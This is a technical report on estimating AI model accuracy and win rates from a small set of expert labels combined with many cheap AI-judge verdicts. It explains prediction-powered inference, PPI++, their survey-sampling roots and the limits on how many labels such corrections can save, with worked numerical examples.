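# Evaluating AI models with few ground-truth labels: semi-supervised and weakly supervised estimates and their errors

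## Why a few labels give a blurred picture of a model's accuracy

Semi-supervised evaluation uses a small number of checked outputs and a large number of unchecked ones to estimate how well an AI model performs. Weakly supervised evaluation replaces some or all of the checking with easily obtained but fallible judgments from simple rules or other models. Survey researchers and medical statisticians developed much of the statistics long ago for problems such as estimating how common a disease is from a test that sometimes errs. These methods matter for AI because developers can generate millions of outputs, but an expert has to read them one at a time.

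An evaluator usually wants to know an average. Each output scores 1 if it has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is the model's accuracy if the property is being correct, its win rate if the property is beating a rival's answer, and its harm rate if the property is being harmful. An output's gold label is the trusted verdict on whether it has the property. This label usually comes from an expert, and the methods in this report treat it as the truth.

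### What a gold label costs

That last point is a convention, and sometimes it fits poorly. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked people in each occupation to compare finished pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. The team also trained an automated grader, which is faster and cheaper, and its judgments matched the experts' 66% of the time.

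In medicine the label can be an event, so that money alone doesn't buy it. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, used Boston hospital records where one outcome was whether a patient returned to the emergency department within 30 days. An evaluator has to wait for that. Where the label is a clinician's opinion, the cost is the clinician's time. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, logged 919 hours from 20 clinicians who wrote scoring guides for AI-drafted medical notes. Each accepted guide took about 18 minutes, or $29.50 at $100 an hour, against two cents for a guide written by a language model. (Several of these researchers work for the company that makes the note-writing system.)

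Safety review is also difficult because what reviewers are looking for is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy. Human review made such studies slow, expensive and therefore infrequent. Using a language model to label posts cut the operating cost more than tenfold.

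### The standard error of a proportion

Suppose the model is right with probability p on an output drawn at random. The gold label is then 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and its average is p. A label of 1 lies 1 − p away from that average and a label of 0 lies p away. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging n independent labels divides the variance by n. Taking the square root brings the result back to the scale of the accuracy itself:

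standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth across all the samples the evaluator might have drawn. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every benchmark score. He also explains that even a fixed list of questions has a sampling error, because the questions represent a much larger population of questions that could have been on the list.

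For a model that is right 80% of the time, the formula gives these figures, in percentage points:

| Gold labels | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.7 | ± 11.1 |
| 200 | 2.8 | ± 5.5 |
| 800 | 1.4 | ± 2.8 |
| 3,200 | 0.7 | ± 1.4 |

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many. An interval of ± 1 point would need about 6,150 labels. If each takes an expert an hour, that is roughly three years of full-time work for one person. Rare events require even more labels. Measuring a harm rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01% takes about 100,000 gold labels, nearly all of which will be "harmless".

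The formula also depends on conditions that evaluators often violate. The sample must be random, and Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, points out that the usual guarantee assumes the test questions never reached the training process, which is hard to ensure for models trained on most of the internet. The labels must be independent too. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

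Small samples also make the textbook 95% confidence interval unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The interval can also have zero width. If 200 gold labels include no harmful outputs, the estimated standard error is zero, yet a model that produces one harmful output in 200 on average has a 37% chance of giving that result. The Wilson interval, an alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0 to about 1.9% in this case.

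### The running example

The later sections reuse one example. A model has produced 10,200 outputs and is right on 80% of them, though the evaluator doesn't know this. An expert has graded 200, picked at random, and these are the labelled sample. The other 10,000 are the unlabelled pool. An AI judge, which is a language model asked to grade another model's outputs, has given every one of the 10,200 a pass or a fail. These verdicts are cheap labels. (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) starts from the same arrangement, except that the quantity wanted is the rate of failure.)

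Two numbers describe the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that it passes, here 0.95. Its specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails, here 0.60. In the pool of 10,000 we should therefore expect about these counts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truly right | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Truly wrong | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

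The evaluator now has two poor options. The 200 gold labels alone give an estimate that is correct on average but has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a result of 76% or 84% would not be surprising. The judge alone gives 84% with a standard error of under 0.4 points, which looks far better, but the estimate is 4 points too high. Judging a million more outputs would shrink the standard error towards zero without correcting this 4-point bias.

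Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from sample to sample, and variance measures the spread between samples. The average squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. This is about 8 for the gold labels (2.8 squared) and about 16 for the judge, nearly all of it from bias. The two errors would be equal at about 100 gold labels. With only 50, an evaluator would get closer to the truth on average by using the judge's estimate, which I suspect is part of why people do it.

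The judge's interval does not show how far off its estimate is. It runs from about 83.3% to 84.7%, and intervals calculated this way from repeated samples would almost always miss the true 80%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a similar judge (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70) on 1,000 outputs, repeating each setting 10,000 times. The judge-only 95% intervals had coverage near zero except at a few values of the true accuracy, where the judge's two kinds of mistake, passing wrong outputs and failing correct ones, cancel out. In the running example, they cancel at a true accuracy of about 89%. The judge overestimates accuracy below that point, because there are more wrong outputs for it to pass, and underestimates accuracy above it.

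### How much a verdict is worth

Youden's J is the sum of sensitivity and specificity, minus one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdict carries no information. The judge in the running example has a J of 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55.

Plain agreement with the expert is a poor substitute. This judge agrees with the gold label on 88% of outputs, which sounds comfortable, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 80% and would have a J of 0. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show where J comes from. Write the share of outputs that the judge passes as a function of the true accuracy:

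pass rate = J × true accuracy + (1 − specificity).

J is the slope of this line. If a new version of the model raises true accuracy from 80% to 90%, the judge's estimate rises from 84% to 89.5%, a gain of 5.5 points instead of 10.

Real judges have J values both above and below 0.55. Collot and colleagues report two judges of safety violations with J of 0.61 and 0.49, where sensitivity is the share of violations that the judge flags. Ranking the two by agreement with the gold labels would have put the one with the lower J first, because it raised fewer false alarms and only 8.3% of the items were violations. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models grade feedback on students' faulty programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which puts J at around 0.2.

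The judge's raw figure can be far off even when J is high. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a policy that 0.1% of views violate. Suppose a labeller catches every violation but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless views. Its J is 0.999, but it produces about as many false detections as true ones, so the measured rate is about double the real one.

### Why unlabelled outputs carry information

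Outputs that nobody has checked help to estimate the model's accuracy because the judge's verdict is correlated with whether an output is right. Of the 8,400 outputs in the pool that the judge passes, about 90% are right; of the 1,600 that it fails, 25% are. The pool shows very precisely how often the judge passes an output, and the labelled sample shows how often passed and failed outputs are right. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the two sources of information in the design.

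Suppose the judge passes 176 of the 200 labelled outputs (88%) but only 84% of the pool. The labelled sample has probably drawn more than its share of right answers by chance, and samples like this one have an average accuracy of 82.6% by their gold labels. Only the pool lets the evaluator notice this and lower the estimate. If J were 0, the discrepancy would not be evidence about accuracy, and the pool would be useless.

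The pool alone is not enough, however. A pass rate of 84% could come from a model that is right 80% of the time and the judge described above. It could also come from a model that is right 90% of the time and a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, or from a model that is right 60% of the time and a judge that passes every right answer and fails only 40% of the wrong ones. Even unlimited judge verdicts could not separate these cases, so statisticians say the accuracy is not identifiable from them. Something else must determine it, and there are two candidates.

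### Two routes

An evaluator can use gold labels to correct the judge's figure for the pool, by comparing the judge with the expert on the labelled sample. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average error, while an older correction from medical testing uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, trace the idea to survey sampling and prove that their intervals are valid however good or bad the judge is. At least in the basic version, the labelled sample and the pool must come from the same population. Under that condition, a bad judge makes the estimate less precise, and the evaluator can see this in the width of the interval.

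The alternative is to replace some or all of the labels with an assumption. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) recovers the accuracies of several classifiers from their predictions alone, assuming that the classifiers err independently. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (Welinder, Welling and Perona, 2012) gives the example of a biologist who downloads software for classifying fruit fly behaviour and can't tell whether it still works under her own lighting. It assumes that the software's confidence scores follow one standard curve for each true class, and can then estimate the software's performance with as few as 10 gold labels.

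This is much cheaper, but some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method of estimating a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled examples works for every way in which new data can differ from the data it was trained on. A false assumption, like the uncorrected judge, biases the estimate, and more unlabelled data will not remove that bias. Welinder and colleagues found this with a set of handwritten digits, where the scores did not follow the assumed curves and the performance estimate was biased.

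## Correcting cheap labels with a small random labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the judge's average error from the labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's accuracy estimate for the pool. In the running example, the judge's estimate is 84% and the true accuracy is 80%.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

Take the labelled sample from the previous section, in which the judge happened to pass 176 of the 200 outputs. If the judge erred at its usual rates, the expert's verdicts would look roughly like this:

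| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truly right | 159 | 6 | 165 |
| Truly wrong | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The evaluator first averages the judge's labels over the pool, which gives a pass rate of 84%. On the labelled sample, the judge passes 88% of the outputs and the expert passes 82.5%, so the judge overstates the pass rate there by 5.5 points. Subtracting this from 84% gives a PPI estimate of 78.5%.

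Let C be the cheap label of an output and Y its gold label, each 1 or 0. Then

PPI estimate = (average of C over the pool) − (average of C − Y over the labelled sample).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn is the true accuracy. The proof below uses E for the average over the population that both sets of outputs come from.

E[PPI estimate] = E[C] − E[C − Y]

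= E[C] − E[C] + E[Y] = E[Y].

This argument does not depend on the judge's accuracy. The estimate would be unbiased even if the judge passed outputs at random or failed every right answer. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) makes the same argument for surveys, where a model predicts the answers of people who were not asked.

The proof requires the labelled sample and the pool to be random draws from the same population. The evaluator must also choose the judge before using the labels.

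### The standard error after correction

The two averages in the formula come from separate sets of outputs, so their variances add:

variance = Var(C − Y) / n + Var(C) / N,

where n is the number of labelled outputs and N the size of the pool. In the running example the judge's error C − Y is +1 on the 8% of outputs that are wrong but pass, −1 on the 4% that are right but fail, and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.04 and its mean square is 0.12, so its variance is 0.12 − 0.04² = 0.1184. Dividing by 200 gives 0.000592. The pool adds 0.84 × 0.16 / 10,000, or about 0.000013. The square root of the total is a standard error of 2.5 points, against 2.8 for the gold labels alone.

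That is a modest improvement for 10,000 judge verdicts. Nearly all the remaining variance comes from the 200 labels, so adding more verdicts would barely reduce it.

PPI can also do worse than ignoring the judge. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, work out when. If the labelled outputs are a small fraction of the total, PPI beats the gold labels alone only if

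Var(C) < 2 Cov(Y, C).

The covariance, Cov(Y, C), measures how much the two labels vary together. For pass/fail labels it equals the variance of the gold label times Youden's J, here 0.16 × 0.55 = 0.088. Twice that is 0.176, which exceeds the judge's variance of 0.134, so PPI helps. If the judge instead had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.60, J would be 0.30, the judge's variance would be 0.230, and twice the covariance would be only 0.096. The PPI estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 3.9 points, and the evaluator would do better to use the gold labels alone.

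### PPI++ and the best weight

The trouble is easier to see after rearranging the formula. The PPI estimate is also the gold-label average plus the difference between the judge's two pass rates:

82.5% + (84% − 88%) = 78.5%.

The labelled sample's pass rate is 4 percentage points too high, so PPI subtracts 4 points from the accuracy. This is too much, because about 90% of passed outputs are correct and so are 25% of failed ones. With those rates, a pass rate 4 points too high raises the expected share of correct outputs by only about 2.6 points. Subtracting all 4 points would be right if every passed output were correct and every failed one wrong.

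Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, put a weight λ on the adjustment:

PPI++ estimate = (average of Y over the labelled sample) + λ × (average of C over the pool − average of C over the labelled sample).

With λ = 1 this is PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the gold-label average. The bracket is zero on average, so any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased. The weight does change the variance, which is now

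Var(Y) / n − 2λ Cov(Y, C) / n + λ² Var(C) (1/n + 1/N).

This is a quadratic in λ. Setting its slope to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

λ* = Cov(Y, C) / [ (1 + n/N) Var(C) ].

For the running example, λ* = 0.088 / (1.02 × 0.1344), or about 0.64, which lowers the standard error to 2.3 points. In the sample above, the estimate becomes 82.5% − 0.64 × 4% = 79.9%, closer to the true 80% than PPI's 78.5%.

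| | Judge with J = 0.55 | Judge with J = 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard error, gold labels alone | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Standard error, PPI | 2.5 points | 3.9 points |
| Standard error, PPI++ with the best weight | 2.3 points | 2.7 points |
| Best weight | 0.64 | 0.20 |

As a judge's labels become less informative, the best weight shrinks towards zero and the PPI++ estimate approaches the one from the gold labels alone. A judge that was reliably wrong would get a negative weight and still be useful.

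A simulation by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows how much the weight can matter. They drew outcomes from a bell curve and added random noise to them to make predictions. When the noise has the same variance as the outcomes, the formulas above predict that PPI will be about as precise as the labels alone, while PPI++ will have about half the variance. The simulated intervals agreed with these predictions, and PPI++ was essentially never worse than PPI or the labels alone at any noise level.

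The evaluator has to estimate λ*, usually from the same labels. This biases the estimate slightly, but the bias shrinks as 1/n and the standard error only as 1/√n, so the bias soon stops mattering. The estimated weight can also be imprecise. The PPI++ paper takes the covariance from the labelled sample and the judge's variance from all the outputs, which in this sample gives a weight of 0.51 and an estimate of 80.5%. Taking both from the labelled sample gives 0.64 and 79.9%. With 200 labels, the choice changes the estimate by about half a point, well within the standard error. With very few labels, errors in the weight can cancel the gain, as the next section discusses.

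### Where the estimator comes from

A statistical office often has some information about everyone in a country, from a census or tax register, but can afford to interview only a few thousand people. In 1976 Cassel and others proposed predicting the answer for every person, adding up the predictions, and correcting the total using the prediction errors found in the interviews. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) gives this "difference estimator" and notes that it is unbiased however poor the predictions are.

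Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, finds that the difference estimator and PPI are identical when estimating an average. PPI++ matches the generalized regression estimator from the same literature, with λ in place of a regression slope. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention survey sampling in the PPI++ paper, but describe its techniques as limited to simple quantities and as not using machine learning. The second claim is wrong, because the official-statistics paper lists work that built the estimator on regression trees in 2019 and on random forests in 2023.

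Mozer also finds that the two traditions estimate different things. A survey statistician estimates a quantity for the members of a fixed population only. If the evaluator cares about exactly these 10,200 outputs, the judge's overall pass rate has no sampling error, and the standard error of PPI drops slightly, from 2.46 points to 2.41. If the outputs represent everything the model might produce, the correct standard error is 2.46 points.

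Mozer's other warning is more serious for anyone comparing models, because it means each model needs its own correction. Suppose an evaluator pools the labelled outputs of two models and computes one average error for the judge. This shared correction cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one model's corrected score from the other's. If the judge overrates model A by 4 points and model B by 9, the comparison is wrong by 5 points, however many labels the evaluator adds. Mozer derives this for the two arms of a randomized trial, and it carries over directly to two models.

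The same formula appears in work on missing data, if an output without a gold label is treated as a case whose outcome is missing. Augmented inverse-probability weighting, which Robins and others developed in the 1990s, averages a prediction over all the cases and adds the errors in the observed cases, each divided by the probability of observing that case. In the running example the expert labels one output in 51, so each labelled error is multiplied by 51. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that using the judge's raw verdict as the prediction gives the PPI++ formula with λ = 1/(1 + n/N), which is 0.98 here.

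Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) seem to have been the first to use the method to evaluate language systems, in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They derived it from control variates, a standard way to reduce noise in simulations by subtracting from a noisy quantity another quantity that is correlated with it and has a known average. Their cheap labels were scores such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a system's text shares with a reference text. They collected 10,000 human judgments of news summaries and answers to questions to check how many judgments the method would have saved.

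It saved between 7% and 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased estimator using the same metric could guarantee a smaller variance, so changing the formula could not have guaranteed a larger saving.

Part of the problem was the metric, ROUGE, whose correlation with human judgment on individual answers was only 0.31 for one question-answering system. Across all the systems, 56% of the distinct answers were correct but scored below 0.5, often because they were worded differently from the reference answers. If a score above 0.5 counts as a pass, the paper's figures give ROUGE a sensitivity of 0.26, a specificity of 0.95 and a J of about 0.2.

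Disagreement between annotators also limited the savings. On most of the questions that Chaganty and colleagues asked, annotators' judgements of the same text varied about as much as quality did between texts. An automatic metric can't remove that noise, because it comes from the gold labels. With perfectly consistent annotators and the same metrics, the savings would have been 30% to 41%. Asking people to edit a summary until it was good, and measuring how much they changed, cut the relative noise to about a third of what a rating scale gave.

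The 2023 paper by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended the same subtraction to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities that an analyst finds by minimizing a loss, a measure of how badly a candidate value fits the data. The analyst computes the loss with cheap labels on the pool, then corrects it by how much the loss changes when gold labels replace cheap ones on the labelled sample. The original procedure tested candidate values one at a time, which was impractical for more than two or three coefficients. PPI++ replaced that search with ordinary optimization.

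### The best use of a cheap label

All of these estimators approximate one ideal correction. The best prediction of an output's gold label from its cheap label alone is the expected gold label, which is 0.905 if the judge passed the output and 0.25 if the judge failed it. The ideal method averages these predictions over all the outputs, labelled and unlabelled, then adds the average of gold label minus prediction over the labelled sample.

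The evaluator doesn't know the values 0.905 and 0.25 but can estimate them from the labelled sample above, where 159 of the 176 passed outputs are right (0.903) and 6 of the 24 failed outputs are right (0.25). Assigning every output the estimate for its group and averaging over all the outputs gives 79.9%, the same answer as PPI++.

Chen and colleagues prove that no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples, unless it uses further information or assumptions. They then sort the methods by how closely they approximate the expected gold label. PPI uses the cheap label unchanged, and PPI++ multiplies it by a constant. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes both methods as fitting a line that predicts gold labels from cheap ones. PPI fixes the slope at 1 and fits only the intercept, while PPI++ fits both.

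When the cheap label is only a pass or a fail, the true label has two expected values, one for each cheap label, and a straight line fits two points exactly. PPI++ with the best weight is therefore already optimal. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with judges whose sensitivity and specificity were between 0.6 and 0.8. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ and the ideal estimator gave nearly identical intervals, typically 35–55% narrower than those of plain PPI.

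There is more room for improvement when a judge gives marks from 1 to 5, because the step from 4 to 5 might mean much more than the step from 1 to 2, and a single weight can't capture that difference. In a second simulation, the judge sorted outputs into three grades, and Chen and colleagues gradually moved the average quality of the top grade away from that of the other two. All the corrected estimates kept roughly the right coverage. The intervals were narrowest for the methods that learned a separate value for each grade or a smooth curve through the grades, and widest for PPI.

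The expected gold label can also depend on the output. For example, a judge might be reliable on short answers and poor on long proofs, so its labels should be weighted differently for each. Song and colleagues describe several variants that allow this, including one that splits the outputs into groups and gives each group its own λ. Lee and Kim show that plain PPI is also optimal if its predictor equals the expected gold label given everything known about the output. An evaluator could get closer to such a predictor by training one on the gold labels.

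This creates a problem if the same labels are also used to correct the predictor. A predictor makes smaller errors on the examples it learned from, so its average error on the labelled sample no longer represents its error on the pool. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. When they tested it on house prices predicted from satellite images, the intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often. Rewriting a judge's prompt until it agrees with the expert on the 200 labelled outputs carries the same risk. The usual remedy is to divide the labelled sample into parts and correct each part with a predictor trained on the others. Lee and Kim also offer a version for averages that trains the predictor only once and increases the variance to account for the reuse.

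### Model scores and head-to-head comparisons

In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) reported the first broad test on current kinds of model. They measured the gain as effective sample size, the number of gold labels that would give the same precision without the unlabelled pool. (In the running example, 200 labels have an effective sample size of about 309 with PPI++ and about 264 with PPI.) For each test, they hid most of the labels in a fully labelled dataset, so they could compare every estimate with the answer from the full data. They repeated this with 250 random splits.

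In their first test, which needed no judge, they estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used each classifier's confidence in its top answer as the cheap label. The effective sample size rose by about 50%. PPI and PPI++ did almost equally well, presumably because the confidence scores were already close to the true chance of being right.

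The second test involved models that predict how mutations affect a protein. The gold labels were laboratory measurements, and the cheap labels came from another prediction model. PPI++ again gained about 50%, but plain PPI did worse than using the laboratory measurements alone. When a mediocre predictor supplied the cheap labels, PPI++ still gained 10%.

Their third test used Chatbot Arena, a website (now called Arena) where people see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. A single accuracy doesn't suit this kind of data, so the site's ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a score. The chance that model B beats model A depends only on the difference between their scores:

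P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of A − score of B)).

Fitting the scores means minimizing a loss over the votes, and PPI++ corrects that loss as described above. Boyeau and colleagues took 16,000 votes on 20 models and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge the same pairs of answers. The effective sample size rose by 20–25%, and by up to 35% with other judges. These gains are smaller than in the other two tests, and one likely reason is that people's preferences between two chatbot answers are hard to predict.

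Chen and colleagues had less success with Arena data. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rival models, using 414 to 494 votes per pair and treating a random tenth as gold labels. Their judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values between 0.14 and 0.46. For three of the six judge-rival pairings, the uncorrected judge's 90% intervals missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should, and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI.

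Chen and colleagues did not include an estimate from the gold labels alone in this comparison. The textbook formula gives a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide for 41 to 49 votes on a nearly even contest. So the correction made the judges safe to use, but the corrected estimate seems to be no more precise than one from the gold labels alone.

On real leaderboards, the site chooses which models to compare partly on the basis of earlier votes. It may favour close contests or new models, so the votes are not a simple random sample. If people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the ranking depends on which pairs the site favoured, even with unlimited votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability with which the site chose that pair,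 much as in the missing-data method. It also gives each pair of models its own weight λ, since a judge may predict some contests better than others.

According to Sargent and colleagues, the model in first place on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could have had any true rank from 1 to 29, given the data. In their synthetic experiments, the method cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% at the same precision. But they prove that, unless the judge is perfect, the site must keep choosing some comparisons at random.

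### Search results

Search engine quality is commonly measured by Precision@K, the share of the first K results that are relevant to the query. People and AI judges grade one result at a time, but the evaluator wants an average over queries. In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) adapted PPI++ to this case at Amazon. For each query, their method lists all 2^K patterns of relevant and irrelevant results, computes each pattern's probability from the judge's confidence, and averages Precision@K over the patterns, weighted by those probabilities.

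Precision@K is an average, so its expected value is the average of the K probabilities and can be computed without the listing. The longer calculation would matter for a measure such as whether at least one result is relevant.

Divekar and Majumder tested the method on a public set of shopping queries, with 30 gold-labelled queries, 60,000 unlabelled ones and Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. The standard error fell from 4.45 points to 3.50. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) repeats this as the main result. However, another table in the original paper gives the method's error as 4.45 in what looks like the same setting, which would mean no improvement. That table also shows the error rising as the unlabelled pool grows from 300 queries to 60,000, when in theory it should fall slightly. The figures seem to rest on only 50 random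 draws of the labelled sample, too few to measure a standard error to better than about 10%. Divekar and Majumder also adjusted the judge's scores using the labelled set, which risks using the same labels both to adjust the scores and to correct the estimate.

Divekar and Majumder then used the method on a live shopping service in India, to choose between two ways of rewriting customers' queries. Engineers labelled 100 queries in about two hours, and the judge graded 8,400 more. Amazon then tried both versions on customers. One raised daily sales by 4.1% and the other by 1.7%. Divekar and Majumder report that their estimates had predicted which version would do better.

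Their table gives weaker support than that. It compares the two versions six times, at three values of K under both a strict and a loose definition of relevance. The corrected estimates favour each version in three comparisons, always by less than a point. Both versions beat the existing search in all six, so the method did show that rewriting queries was worthwhile. Estimates from the 100 gold labels alone favoured the first version every time.

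## How many labels the correction can save

The judge in the running example agrees with the expert on 88% of outputs, yet the PPI++ estimate from 200 gold labels is only as precise as one from about 309 gold labels alone. Unlimited judge verdicts would raise that number only to 313.

### The correlation ceiling

The limit depends on ρ, the correlation between cheap and gold labels. This is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, so

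ρ² = Cov(Y, C)² / ( Var(Y) Var(C) ).

Putting the best weight λ* into the variance formula for PPI++ gives

variance = ( Var(Y) / n ) × ( 1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N) ).

As the pool grows, n/N shrinks to zero and the variance falls towards Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)/n. The gold labels alone have a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the effective sample size can never exceed

n / (1 − ρ²).

In the running example, ρ² is 0.088² / (0.16 × 0.1344) = 0.36, so ρ is 0.6 and each gold label with the correction is at most as informative as 1.56 gold labels without it. The judge's verdicts account for 36% of the variance in the gold labels, and only more gold labels can average out the other 64%.

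The squared correlation is also the share of gold labels that the evaluator can do without. With unlimited judge verdicts, 128 gold labels would give the same precision as 200 without a judge.

| Correlation | Most that one gold label can be worth | Share of labels saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 90% |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that for pass/fail labels, no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance than PPI++ with the best weight. Their result holds for any number of labels, while the similar result by Chen and colleagues in the previous section is about large samples.

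In the proof, three unknown numbers describe the data: the model's accuracy, the judge's sensitivity and the judge's specificity. A standard result, the Cramér–Rao bound, sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator, based on how sharply the probability of the data changes as these numbers change. Dorner and colleagues calculated this limit with algebra software and found that it equals the variance of PPI++. The theorem covers random samples and estimators that use only the labels, not the content of the outputs.

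### Why high agreement is not enough

For pass/fail labels the covariance is Youden's J times Var(Y), so

ρ² = J² × Var(Y) / Var(C).

The gain depends on which mistakes the judge makes as well as how many, so the agreement rate alone does not determine it. A judge with 88% agreement makes 12 mistakes in every 100 outputs. If all 12 are correct outputs that the judge fails, each gold label in the running example can be worth up to 2.13 labels used without the correction. The judge in the example actually passes eight wrong outputs and fails four correct ones, which lowers the figure to 1.56. The worst mixture of 12 mistakes gives 1.52.

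A judge with the same agreement rate can even be useless. Suppose a model is right on 93.6% of its outputs, and the judge passes a random 93.6% of them. The judge and the expert will agree 88% of the time. The judge's pass rate equals the model's true accuracy, so the judge has no bias, but its correlation with the gold labels is zero. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%. The pool doesn't help because the evaluator doesn't know that the judge is unbiased, and measuring the judge's bias takes as many gold labels as measuring the model's accuracy directly.

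They also show that ρ² cannot exceed the smaller of the judge's sensitivity and specificity when J is not negative. Most of the language models that Jain and colleagues tested on feedback to students caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With a judge whose sensitivity is that low, one gold label can be worth at most 1.33 gold labels used without the judge, however many verdicts the evaluator collects.

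High agreement does not guarantee a correct ranking either if the evaluator uses the judge without correction. A judge with 88% agreement could overrate one model by 12 points and underrate another by 12, so the order is certain only if the true gap exceeds 24 points. Leading models are often a few points apart or less, and guaranteeing their order would require an agreement rate above 99% for every model.

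This is a practical problem when the judge grades answers by comparing them with its own. Whenever a better model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks that model down. Dorner and colleagues prove that on a yes/no task, if every model is right wherever the judge is right, the judge ranks the models in reverse order. To illustrate this, they took the answers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and corrected more and more of the mistakes to simulate a series of better models. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as the judge and 84% accurate itself, ranked these models in reverse order.

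A much less accurate judge can rank models well if its mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes. In another simulation from the same paper, a judge that gave the correct answer 60% of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise ranked the models almost perfectly.

### When the judge is no better than the model

Evaluators most need help with the newest models, but the judge is often an older model. For this case, Dorner and colleagues' main theorem shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% and no higher than the evaluated model's score. The correction can then at most halve the number of gold labels needed for the same precision.

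Counting mistakes shows why. Suppose the model is right on 8,000 of 10,000 outputs and the judge agrees with the expert on 80% of them. The model then has 2,000 wrong outputs, and the judge makes 2,000 mistakes. The judge is most informative if it fails every wrong output and makes all its mistakes by failing right ones. Every output it passes is then right, but only half of the 4,000 it fails are wrong.

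A coin toss has a variance of 0.25, so the judge leaves a variance of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 unexplained. Without the judge, the variance is 0.16, which is 1.6 times as large. For a model with accuracy p, the same calculation gives a maximum ratio of 2p, which approaches 2 only as p approaches 1.

It also shows how good a judge would have to be to save much more. If the judge makes ε mistakes for each mistake by the model, and the model is right more than half the time, a gold label can be worth at most

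p (1 + 1/ε).

The judge in the running example makes 12 mistakes for every 20 by the model, so ε is 0.6 and a gold label used with the correction is worth at most 2.13 labels used without it, as above. For a gold label to be worth ten, the judge would have to agree with the expert on at least 98.3% of outputs, and its only mistakes would have to be failing correct outputs.

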